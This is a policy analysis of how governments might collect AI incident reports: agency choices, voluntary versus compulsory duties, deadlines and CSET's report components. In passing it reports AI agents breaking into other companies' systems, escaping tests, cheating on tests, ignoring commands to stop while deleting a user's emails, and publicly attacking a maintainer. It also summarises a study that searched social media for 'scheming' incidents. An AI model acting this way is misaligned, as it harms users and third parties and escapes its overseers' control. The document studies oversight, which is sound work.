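CISA has an advantage over NIST in speed. Dixon and Frase write that the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to set up compulsory reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report that they have paid a ransom. Guidelines also require federal civilian agencies to alert CISA to incidents in their own systems within one hour. The two memos describe no comparable emergency role for NIST. However, CISA is at a disadvantage on trust, because a company that deals with it under legal compulsion may be more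 guarded than it would be with NIST.

Some events would concern both CISA and NIST. If a developer's AI agent broke into a power company during a test, the power company would report to CISA under CIRCIA, while the developer could report to a hub at NIST. The power company would know what the agent damaged, and the developer would know what task it was working on. Unless the two agencies match their records, neither will have the full account, and a later count may treat the event as two incidents.

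### What a hub at NIST would cost

Croxton and colleagues estimate that creating and maintaining the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They base the lower bound on the initial funding to establish and staff NIST's AI Safety Institute, for which they give no figure. They base the upper bound on CIRCIA's funding in the 2024 financial year, which was $73.9 million. They note that CIRCIA is compulsory and requires the government to write new rules, which is presumably why they expect a voluntary hub to cost less. But they don't explain why they set the upper bound at about a third of CIRCIA's funding.

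The larger problem is that the estimate includes no forecast of how many reports will arrive. NASA's aviation reporting system took in about two million reports between 1975 and 2023, or roughly 42,000 a year. If an AI hub received as many, it would have roughly $240 to $600 to spend on each. That might be enough to read and classify a short account of a harmless event, but not to have specialists work through days of logs to reconstruct what an agent did.

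An AI hub might receive many more reports than this, because it would be open to the public and would accept reports of hazards as well as incidents. It might receive far fewer if companies stayed away, as they did with rail reporting. The estimate is therefore best read as the cost of a small office with some technical staff. If unread reports pile up, or staff stop following up credible threats, Congress has probably given the hub too little money.

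### DSIT and the three British steps

Shaffer Shane found that some British regulators will collect incident reports but are unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm that the most advanced systems may cause. The argument for DSIT is that a central department can see incidents across sectors. It could pass early warnings to the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the government's Central AI Risk Function for their risk assessments.

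The plan begins with the government's own use of AI. The UK already has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template public bodies use to publish details of their algorithmic tools. Shaffer Shane suggests adding incidents to it. If a system wrongly stopped someone's benefits, the department responsible would report the failure to a central government body, which might also publish the report.

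Government departments are an easy place to start, because ministers can instruct them without having to persuade any company. Officials would also get practice in writing and reading reports before companies had to file any. But departments would have to report failures that embarrass them. The reluctance that Wei and Heim describe in regulators could be stronger here, since the same government would run the AI, write the report and receive it. Publishing the reports would help, because claimants and journalists could then point out what was missing.

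When DSIT surveys regulators and experts in the second step, it would need to learn who has information about each gap and what might lead them to share it. For example, a medical regulator may already hear about faulty diagnostic software, while nobody collects reports about AI companions.

In the third step, DSIT builds its own capacity, which might include a pilot database. The database would begin with the most urgent gap and could eventually take in every report that UK regulators collect. Combining these reports would be difficult if each regulator had spent years using its own form and definitions, so it would help if DSIT agreed on a common form during the survey.

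It is unclear whether the government has taken any of these steps. The Commons committee found in November 2026 that the country still had no mandatory incident reporting, but none of CLTR's steps would have obliged companies to report, so the government may still have taken some of them. An incident section in the transparency standard, a published survey of regulators or a working database at DSIT would be better evidence.

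### CSET's federated framework

Dixon and Frase propose a federated framework. Its minimum requirements, set centrally, would include standard information that every report must disclose and an authoritative classification of harms. Each sector would adapt the rules to its privacy concerns and legal requirements. For instance, a health agency might need special rules for patient records, while a transport agency might want data from the vehicle. Organisations outside government could use the same framework.

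They base this on problems with incident reporting in American hospitals. The National Quality Forum, a non-profit, drew up a list of "serious reportable events" as a voluntary standard for the states. More than half the states and the District of Columbia built compulsory reporting systems on it. Some wrote the list into law unchanged, some added, removed or reworded events, and others used it only as a starting point for their own lists, with none of its language. As a result, researchers struggled to combine the states' figures into a national dataset that could show which problems were common.

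The hospital case also points to a weakness in the federated framework. The states had a common list, but their data became incompatible because each state was free to change it. If AI agencies can adapt the central rules as freely, their data will become incompatible too. To prevent this, "adapt" would have to mean that a sector may add to the minimum but not remove or reword any part of it, and the central authority would need the legal power to enforce this.

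NIST doesn't currently have that kind of power. Congress could grant it, but NIST would then be issuing binding rules to other agencies and perhaps to companies, and it might lose some of the neutrality that led ARI to choose it. Congress could instead write the minimum into the law and leave NIST to maintain the technical definitions.

The main alternative is to rely on existing regulators. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, recommended that these regulators receive reports of the most concrete and severe events. Dixon and Frase object that most AI is too general for this, so some incidents would fall outside any single regulator's remit. The same fault may cause a chatbot to give one user bad medical advice and another bad financial advice, and neither a health regulator nor a financial regulator would see the connection.

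Rules can become inconsistent when several regulators write their own, as in cybersecurity. Dixon and Frase list cybersecurity reporting duties with different deadlines, though they treat the field as an example of clear standards. Banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours, while credit unions have 72 hours to notify theirs. Public companies must also disclose breaches under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, so a listed bank may have to report one attack to two agencies. A federated framework for AI is failing if companies have to rewrite the same report for each agency, or if officials can't add one agency's figures to another's.

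### An agency that can act

Ortega's national security scheme needs a much more powerful agency, because the agency would coordinate the emergency response as well as receive developers' reports, and could order changes afterwards. NIST issues no such orders, and CLTR's three steps would not give DSIT the power to issue them. The agency would also need staff on duty at night and, probably, people cleared to read intelligence about the attackers.

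The case for sending reports to an agency with the power to act on them is strongest during an attack, because a neutral host would lose time finding someone with that authority. The drawback is less candid reporting, since a developer that expects an order to change its product has reason to describe the event as narrowly as the law allows.

A security agency may also be inclined to keep every report secret, as it would a security flaw whose details could help attackers. But if an AI agent deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood an instruction, other developers need to know, and there may be no attacker to hide the details from. A series of similar incidents at different companies after the agency had learned of the first would be one sign that it was sharing too little.

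### The American arrangement since October 2026

The US government has not chosen a single agency to receive AI incident reports. On 29 September 2026, the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" and a non-binding accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

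The tone changed after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. Its leaders warned companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, a Department of War official and one of its vice chairs, to build a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

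The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA came out the next day. Three of its ten voluntary practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer explains that the guidance sets up channels to all three agencies. Another practice asks developers to open their own channels for reports from affected outsiders. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could tell the developer, and the developer would decide whether to tell the government.

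Parts of this arrangement resemble each of the American designs:

| Design | What the October arrangement shares with it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ARI and FAS | A voluntary channel to NIST | A hub set up by law and open to the public |
| Ortega, Apollo Research | Security officials receive urgent warnings | A legal duty to report, and power to order changes |
| Dixon and Frase, CSET | Several agencies use one definition of a control incident | Minimum rules for other kinds of incident and other sectors |

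The FAS memo's objection that CISA lacks the expertise to deal with discrimination now applies to the whole arrangement. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It does not cover a tenant whom a screening program has wrongly rejected, or a hospital whose diagnostic software is less accurate for some patients.

The arrangement is also less neutral than the one ARI had in mind. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and FTC head Andrew Ferguson is another of its leaders. Within days of the accord, the FTC signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety. A company that reports to the task force is therefore reporting partly to an agency that might take it to court.

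NIST's independence has also come into question. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that staff at NIST's centre for advanced AI were informally reporting to a White House office, and that this arrangement had raised concerns about the centre's independence. Companies may come to assume that incident reports go to the White House, although the arrangement doesn't mean that they do. NIST would then lose much of its advantage over CISA.

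The task force has since tried to reassure companies. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites an anonymous US official's account of a White House meeting on 12 November. Task force members advised agencies that their standards for acting against companies over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. They urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. This nearly reverses October's threats and amounts to an admission that companies will be reluctant to report to a government that might punish them. But it is only advice, so developers can't rely on it until each agency adopts it.

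Michael's reporting system was still in development in November. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, describes Michael discussing work on standard reporting protocols with AI companies at the same meeting. Wasinger and Yang (2026) wrote in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, an opinion piece of 3 December, that the task force's 120-day review reportedly covers how companies should report incidents and how Washington should respond. The 120 days began with the October meeting and end in mid-February 2027.

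Congress may choose a different agency. It has two reporting bills before it. H.R. 9333 would place a voluntary programme at NIST, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would have companies notify the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. Neither bill gives the job to the Department of War. Both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. If they lapse, the task force will probably finish its review before any new bill becomes law.

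## Compulsory reports, voluntary reports and incidents nobody reports

One of the two reporting bills before Congress would make reporting voluntary, and the other would make it compulsory. Dixon and Frase's design for CSET would combine voluntary and compulsory reporting and let the public report as well.

### CSET's three channels

If a hospital's diagnostic software began to miss tumours after an update, CSET's mandatory channel would legally require the organisations it covers to report the missed diagnoses promptly, and they could face legal consequences if they didn't. The voluntary channel would suit a university researcher who found the fault by testing the software on old scans, before it had affected any patient. The citizen channel would take reports from a patient whose tumour the software missed, or from a journalist who had heard from several such patients.

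Dixon and Frase want the mandatory channel because it should produce consistent data with few gaps between sectors. They suggest that adding a voluntary channel may reduce opposition to the mandatory one. The citizen channel is best at catching unexpected failures. Developers usually train AI systems under controlled conditions, so some failures appear only in use, and users may be the first to see them. Dixon and Frase ask governments to involve the groups that biased AI systems harm most in designing this channel.

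American car safety regulation already uses both compulsory and voluntary reports. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report crashes. It also runs a website where anyone can report a problem with a vehicle, a tyre or a child's car seat. NHTSA uses these complaints to open investigations and, when necessary, start recalls.

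Who should report an AI incident is less clear than who should report a car crash. The 2024 brief leaves a later assessment to decide which types of harm the duty covers, how large the harm must be, and which "AI actors" have to report. The brief cites UNESCO's definition of AI actors, which covers anyone involved in any stage of a system's life, from researchers to end users. In the hospital example, that could mean the developer of the underlying model, the company that built the diagnostic product, the hospital and the radiologist. If all four have to report, the agency may receive four accounts of the same missed tumour. But the model developer may never hear about the tumour, so a duty on the developer alone might not produce a report.

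The scale of harm matters as much. The hospital would need to know whether to report a single tumour that the software missed and a radiologist caught an hour later. Most of the other designs could accept CSET's mandatory channel in principle, but companies could not comply with it until a government answered such questions.

### Why a company might volunteer

Reporting to the hub that FAS and ARI proposed would be voluntary, so the hub depends on incentives. Croxton and colleagues suggest giving contributors earlier, real-time or more complete access to the hub's data. A developer that reported how its agent had cheated on a test would learn sooner how other developers' agents had cheated. It could refuse to let the hub share its report with other contributors, but would then lose its privileged access. It would keep that access if it let the hub share a redacted version without its name.

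This incentive is weakest when the hub opens, because it has no reports to read yet. It may also work poorly on the companies whose reports matter most. A leading developer with hundreds of millions of users has far more incidents of its own to study than a start-up, so it would share more than it received. The memo sets no minimum contribution, so a company might file a trivial report to get access.

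Wei and Heim add that competition may discourage voluntary reports. AI developers have been reluctant to share technical details of their models and training data, which other companies may need in order to learn from an incident. The FAA gained the aviation industry's support partly by involving it early in the design of the confidential system that NASA runs. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

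The second incentive in the FAS memo is goodwill. Croxton and colleagues expect voluntary reporting to build public trust and earn companies "favor with enforcement agencies". But the memo also offers confidentiality, and if a company reveals its name only to the hub's staff, no enforcement agency will know to favour it. To get the credit, the company would have to identify itself to an agency that had promised nothing in return.

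Companies sometimes disclose incidents without a legal duty to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against instructions or evade oversight, and it released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and its agents' hacking had already made news that summer. A voluntary hub would work poorly if it received reports mainly from companies whose incidents were already public, or if most reports about a developer's products came from someone other than the developer.

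### Evidence from hospitals, medical devices and cars

Some of the evidence for a legal duty to report comes from hospitals in New York. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state. Dixon and Frase take this as a sign that voluntary systems miss many incidents.

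Some of the gap may be due to definitions. The Joint Commission asks for "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's system may have counted milder ones. But even if nine in ten of New York's events were too mild to qualify, the compulsory system would still have recorded about six times as many. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which runs another voluntary database, says nobody can use that database to work out how often patient safety events happen.

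It is less clear that New York's reports made patients safer. Dixon and Frase point to operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, which fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, after the state used its data to write new protocols in 2001. A drop of eight in one year could be chance, or hospitals could have reported a smaller share of these operations.

The brief's figures for cars need similar care. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After the 2021 order, it recorded 522 crashes in less than two years. The order very likely explains part of the increase, but the first figure counts crashes that NHTSA chose to investigate, while the second counts crashes that companies had to report. More cars also had these systems by then.

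For medical products, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This suggests that the FDA would receive far fewer reports if it relied on doctors and patients to report voluntarily, though it doesn't show how many events nobody reports.

People who have a problem with a product rarely tell the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Requiring companies to report incidents therefore gives the government some of what users have already told the companies. For AI, this works only if the company has a channel for complaints and asks users what happened. China requires AI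 service providers to set up such channels.

A legal duty does not guarantee reports either. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. The group thinks reporting works best when the reporter also wants the problem fixed, or when the law offers some protection in return. Wei and Heim note that penalties for failing to report can help. But a company that expects a lawsuit may keep fewer records, which leaves it with less to report and its engineers with less to learn from.

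Together, these figures are good evidence that a duty to report brings in many more reports, but much weaker evidence that the reports are complete or that they prevent harm.

### Who must report what

Some designs limit compulsory reporting to the worst events. In December 2025 Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed compulsory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a mild case of AI going wrong, in which an agent bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price.

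In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a state could require model developers to report incidents and let downstream users do so voluntarily. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find. Officials would then review the reports and widen the list if necessary, as California has done with its data breach law, which it has amended several times to cover more kinds of information.

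| Design | Who must report, and what | Who may report |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase, CSET | Organisations still to be defined, for certain incidents and near misses | Anyone, including the public |
| Croxton and colleagues, FAS | Nobody | Companies, researchers, civil society and the public |
| Jeanmarie, the Future Society | Companies, for deaths, infrastructure disruption and weapons threats | Companies, for near misses and operational failures |
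| Bommasani and colleagues, California | Model developers, for a short list of harms at first | Downstream users |

The designs differ most over near misses. If an agent escapes from its test environment and a staff member stops it before it reaches another company, the Future Society's proposal would not require the developer to report the incident. CSET's design and Kara's brief for GovAI both aim to make reporting it mandatory.

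Practice in other industries is closer to the Future Society's approach. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree on not punishing people who report their own near misses, since nobody came to harm. However, a pilot's near miss often has witnesses, such as air traffic controllers or another crew. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the developer may be the only one who knows, which is a strong reason to make such reports compulsory. The law could still respect the researchers' view by penalising only companies that hide a near miss.

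In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the state could exempt developers from compulsory reporting if they test their models well enough before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but incident reports are most useful when testing has missed something. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 also happened during tests.

### The objections about cost and lawsuits

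Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a sweeping requirement would burden the companies that build and use AI, and could backfire by collecting information that nobody needs. Thierer would concentrate on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. This is close to Jeanmarie's short list, so the two disagree more about whether a new law would stay narrow than about which events matter.

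Bommasani and colleagues answer that reporting costs companies less than other kinds of regulation, because a company pays only when something goes wrong. Regulators can also ask for fewer documents when an incident is minor. They are right about the cost of filling in forms, but they leave out the cost of monitoring. A developer has to monitor its systems all the time to know whether a reportable event has happened, even in months when it has nothing to report.

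A compulsory system could cost the government much more than a voluntary one. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory cyber reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. By the FAS memo's figures, the voluntary hub would cost at most $250 million over the same period. An AI reporting requirement that applied only to a handful of frontier developers would probably cost far less than the cyber system, which covers operators of critical infrastructure across the country.

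Thierer's other objection is that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make a reporting law hard to pass. Jeanmarie replies that reporting lowers a company's legal risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and it will have documents to prove this if it took part in reporting, learned from other companies' incidents and improved its product. But this argument applies only to companies that fix what they report. If a company reports a fault but doesn't fix it, and someone is then hurt, the report is evidence that the company knew about the fault.

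Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, offers companies a different reason to accept reporting. He told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. People trust aviation because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. This argument supports compulsory reporting better than voluntary reporting, because under a voluntary scheme a careful company that reports 40 incidents looks more dangerous than a careless rival that reports none.

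### How quickly companies must report

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase listed American cybersecurity reporting deadlines of one hour for federal agencies, 24 hours for ransom payments, 36 hours for banks, and 72 hours for credit unions and for substantial incidents at critical infrastructure operators. Federal agencies can report within an hour because they don't have to explain much by then. Federal guidelines moved the search for a root cause to the end of the process so that agencies could alert response teams sooner. Wei and Heim think a similar approach may suit severe AI incidents. A company would send a short notice soon after discovering the incident, and officials would decide whether they needed to respond. The company would add details and the results of its investigation later. Without this second stage, a very short deadline would produce many reports with almost no information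 about the cause.

Reporting deadlines in the AI proposals range from 24 hours in Ortega's scheme to seven days in the AI Incident Reporting Act, and California's law allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, longer than any of these deadlines. At a closed-door meeting in October 2026, several countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reporting when AI systems carry out cyberattacks, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026), a report for the broadcaster CNA.

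Ortega's deadline and the bill's both start when a company discovers an incident. A 24-hour deadline therefore does nothing about an incident that no one has noticed, and a company can avoid the deadline by not looking. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A government that sets a short deadline should also require developers to monitor their systems. If developers keep reporting incidents within a day of discovery but months after they happened, the weakness is in their monitoring.

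A deadline in a statute may also take years to have any effect. The cyber reporting act, CIRCIA, became law in March 2022, but in June 2024 Croxton and colleagues still described it as a programme that required the government to write rules. Meanwhile, other agencies had written their own rules. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 federal count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements at 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. An AI law that depended on new rules could leave a similar gap for the states and other agencies to fill.

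### Searching for incidents that nobody files

Some incidents would reach none of CSET's three channels. A prospective tenant may not know that software rejected their rental application. A programmer whose coding agent deletes a folder may restore the backup and post an angry screenshot without filing a report.

CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory looks for those screenshots. It grew out of concern about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobedience without any concealment. They searched the social network X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, in four steps:

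1. Their software collected posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that had nothing to do with scheming, such as marketing. The researchers told it to keep borderline cases. It kept 183,420 posts.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score out of nine. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of five meant that the post contained clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. 895 posts scored five or more.
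4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand. After they had removed duplicates, 698 incidents remained.

The 183,420 posts are better understood as those that passed a first, deliberately lenient filter than as transcripts, the term used in the abstract. Fewer than one in 200 scored five or more. The study can't show how often AI systems scheme, because nobody knows how many conversations took place without incident.

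About three-quarters of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, and most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Only one incident scored eight, and none scored nine. In the incident that scored eight, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. In another case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring several commands to stop.

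In one of the worse cases, a Google coding agent misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. The study's description sounds like a mistake rather than scheming. That is a problem for a count of scheming, but it matters much less for an incident reporting system, which should record the erased drive whatever the cause.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply discussing the subject more. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion doesn't explain the increase. They allow that AI systems may have become more inclined to scheme, people may have started using more agents, or users may have become better at posting convincing evidence.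 The study has no count of agents in use, so it can't separate the first explanation from the second.

The scoring may also be unreliable. The researchers tested it on 52 posts that two of their experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. This is a good result, but the sample was small and the researchers picked it themselves. Some of the posts Claude scored were about Claude itself, and some of the screenshots could be fake. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, scams and promotional posts, but they accept that some false reports may remain.

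The search also shares some of the bias of press reports. People post what they notice and find surprising, so they are more likely to post about an emptied inbox than about an agent that invented a figure in a long spreadsheet. The study found no clear cases in which a model's stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, possibly because users rarely have a way to notice. X also attracts particular kinds of people, and incidents inside a developer or a bank will seldom appear there.

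A government may best use such a search to check on the other channels. If dozens of users post that an agent ignores commands to stop, and its developer has reported nothing, the agency can ask the developer for its logs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also note that a public post can provide a signal within minutes, while incident databases can take days or months to add a case and EU law gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. They compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report bad reactions to medicines. Officials can't be sure that every report is accurate, but a cluster of similar ones is worth investigating.

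### Reporting beyond frontier developers

Many of the incidents on X involved agents set up by someone other than the model's developer. New York's law identifies frontier models by the cost and computing power of their training. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, would instead judge risk by how much autonomy a system has, where people use it and which tools it controls. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly passed four million users after its release in September.

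Suppose a small company downloads an open model, connects it to a bank account and has it pay invoices. The model's developer can't see what the model does after that. If the model pays a fraudster, the company, its bank and the unpaid supplier each know part of what happened. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy AI, including those that only build on someone else's model.

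Pesticide reporting is a precedent, since pesticides also cause harm far from the manufacturer. Wei and Heim describe a reporting network that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies. Extra reporters can add detail as well as new cases. In the study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that others had filed.

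It would be hard to justify giving a small company the same duty as OpenAI. A lighter arrangement would require only the largest deployers to report and make it easy for everyone else to do so. This would fit both the California report's split and Matias and Zhang's call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They warn that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can reward models for misleading the people investigating an incident. An agent's own account of its actions is therefore a poor substitute for a log.

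### Plans in Australia and Singapore

On 10 November 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced planned legislation that would require frontier AI developers to report incidents rapidly, among other requirements, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The government had ordered a review after OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, and it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one of them, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour as well as of cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that a new regulator could impose significant penalties, but that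 the government had not said when it would introduce the bill.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed an international pilot that would collect some of what compulsory reporting misses. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Wong said that businesses and governments that use AI see serious failures and near misses that may not trigger any existing reporting requirement, AsiaOne reported. Participating countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes the pilot as voluntary. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said expert-level talks would follow but set no timetable.

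## What a report must contain

Singapore's pilot depends on countries agreeing what information to share about an incident. The most detailed proposal is the list of nine components that Dixon and Frase published for CSET in January 2025. They compared AI incident databases and risk frameworks with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. None of the AI databases or frameworks covered everything Dixon and Frase thought a report needed, and few had a systematic way to rate an incident's severity. They designed their list for compulsory reports, but organisations that report voluntarily could use it too, with every answer optional.

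### CSET's nine components

One of the brief's examples is a facial recognition system that wrongly marks shoppers as likely shoplifters, and does so more often if they are women or are Black, Latino or Asian. A shop reporting this to a government agency would cover nine components:

1. Type of event: an incident or a near miss. If a guard searched an innocent shopper, this was an incident. If a colleague noticed the false match and stopped the guard in time, it was a near miss.
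2. Type of harm: physical, environmental, economic, reputational or psychological harm, harm to human rights, or harm to the public interest, which includes critical infrastructure. One event can cause several types. The brief lists harm to rights, psychological harm and economic loss for the shoppers.
3. Mechanism of harm: technical factors, such as a malfunction or corrupted training data, and other factors, such as weak governance or misuse by the guard.
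4. Severity factors: seven measures of how much the incident mattered.
5. Technical information: a system card, a model card and a datasheet. These standard documents describe the whole system, the model with its intended use, and the training data.
6. Context and circumstances: the system's purpose, the sector, the dates, the place, the reporter and any safeguards that already existed.
7. Entities and individuals: the companies that provided, deployed and operated the system, and the people it affected. The shop should state whether these people were users. The shoppers were not, since the shop used the system on them.
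8. Incident response: what anyone did about it, such as switching the system off.
9. Ethical impact: an assessment of the wider consequences, using a tool from UNESCO or the OECD's AI Principles.

Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from other factors partly to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents. But a technical factor can be deliberate, as when an attacker corrupts training data, and weak governance, which is one of the other factors, is usually unintended. In the FAS memo, Croxton and colleagues more simply ask whether the incident resulted from intentional misuse.

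The technical documents, which Dixon and Frase compare to nutrition labels, are also less useful than they seem because they describe the product rather than what happened to one customer. A shop that uses another company's model may not have the datasheet either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends information that is easier to provide, namely a link to whatever the developer has published and the exact version of the model and system. The version matters more because it lets an agency group incidents that involve the same system.

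### The seven severity factors

Suppose the shop learns of the problem when one shopper complains about a search. The table applies CSET's seven factors to the case and estimates when the shop could assess each one.

| Factor | What it measures | In the shop | When the shop could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remediability | Whether the people affected can be made at least as well off as before | The shop can delete the false match but can't undo a public search | After speaking to the shopper |
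| Level of severity | How acutely the harm affected them | A search is worse than a guard's suspicious look, and an arrest is worse than a search | First day, for this shopper |
| Distribution of harm | Whether it fell disproportionately on a person or group | Most false matches are of women or of Black, Latino or Asian shoppers | After comparing error rates |
| Exposed population size | How many people it harmed in total | Every shopper the system wrongly marked | After checking past matches |
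| Duration | How long they experienced the harm | The shopper avoids the area for months | Months later |
| Optionality | Whether people could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output | Shoppers don't know the system is there | First day |
| Frequency | How often they experience the harm | Guards stop the same shopper on every visit | After checking past matches |

The shop could assess only two of the seven factors on the first day. It could also fill in the type of event, the type of harm it knew about, the place, the system's purpose, the existing safeguards and the companies involved. Identifying the mechanism would take longer, because the shop would have to test whether the fault lay in the model, the cameras or the guards' instructions. Dixon and Frase accept that some information will emerge only later. They expect their proposed investigative agency to establish how many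 people an incident exposed and how far staff had relied on the system.

"Exposed population size" needs a clearer definition. Dixon and Frase define it as an estimate of how many people the incident harmed, so it would be zero for any near miss. An autonomous bus that ran a red light with 60 passengers on board would get the same figure as an empty one. If the agency also asked how many people the event could have harmed, it could rank near misses as well as incidents.

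The brief doesn't combine the seven factors into one score. It leaves a severity rating to later research, partly because people and governments judge the same harm differently.

### Long forms and short forms

Croxton and colleagues think a reporting form should "allow maximum information but require as little as possible". They argue that companies would then worry less about leaking sensitive information and spend less time on each report. They don't measure these effects in the memo, but both are plausible. An engineer at the developer could describe an incident in three sentences the same afternoon, while a datasheet might need approval from lawyers and the team that trained the model.

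The AI Incident Database offers some indirect evidence. It hosts several classification schemes, including one from CSET that has 70 criteria by the OECD's count. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of these schemes across the whole database. If the people who maintain the database can't classify every incident in detail, a busy hospital is unlikely to classify its own incidents that way.

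Reports can also be too short. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that existing reporting laws, even when an incident triggers them, require little more than a summary, which policymakers can't act on. The institute suggested that Congress ask OpenAI, among other things, whether it had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, and when it told Hugging Face. A report form that also required the dates when OpenAI noticed the breach and when it told Hugging Face would have answered both questions.

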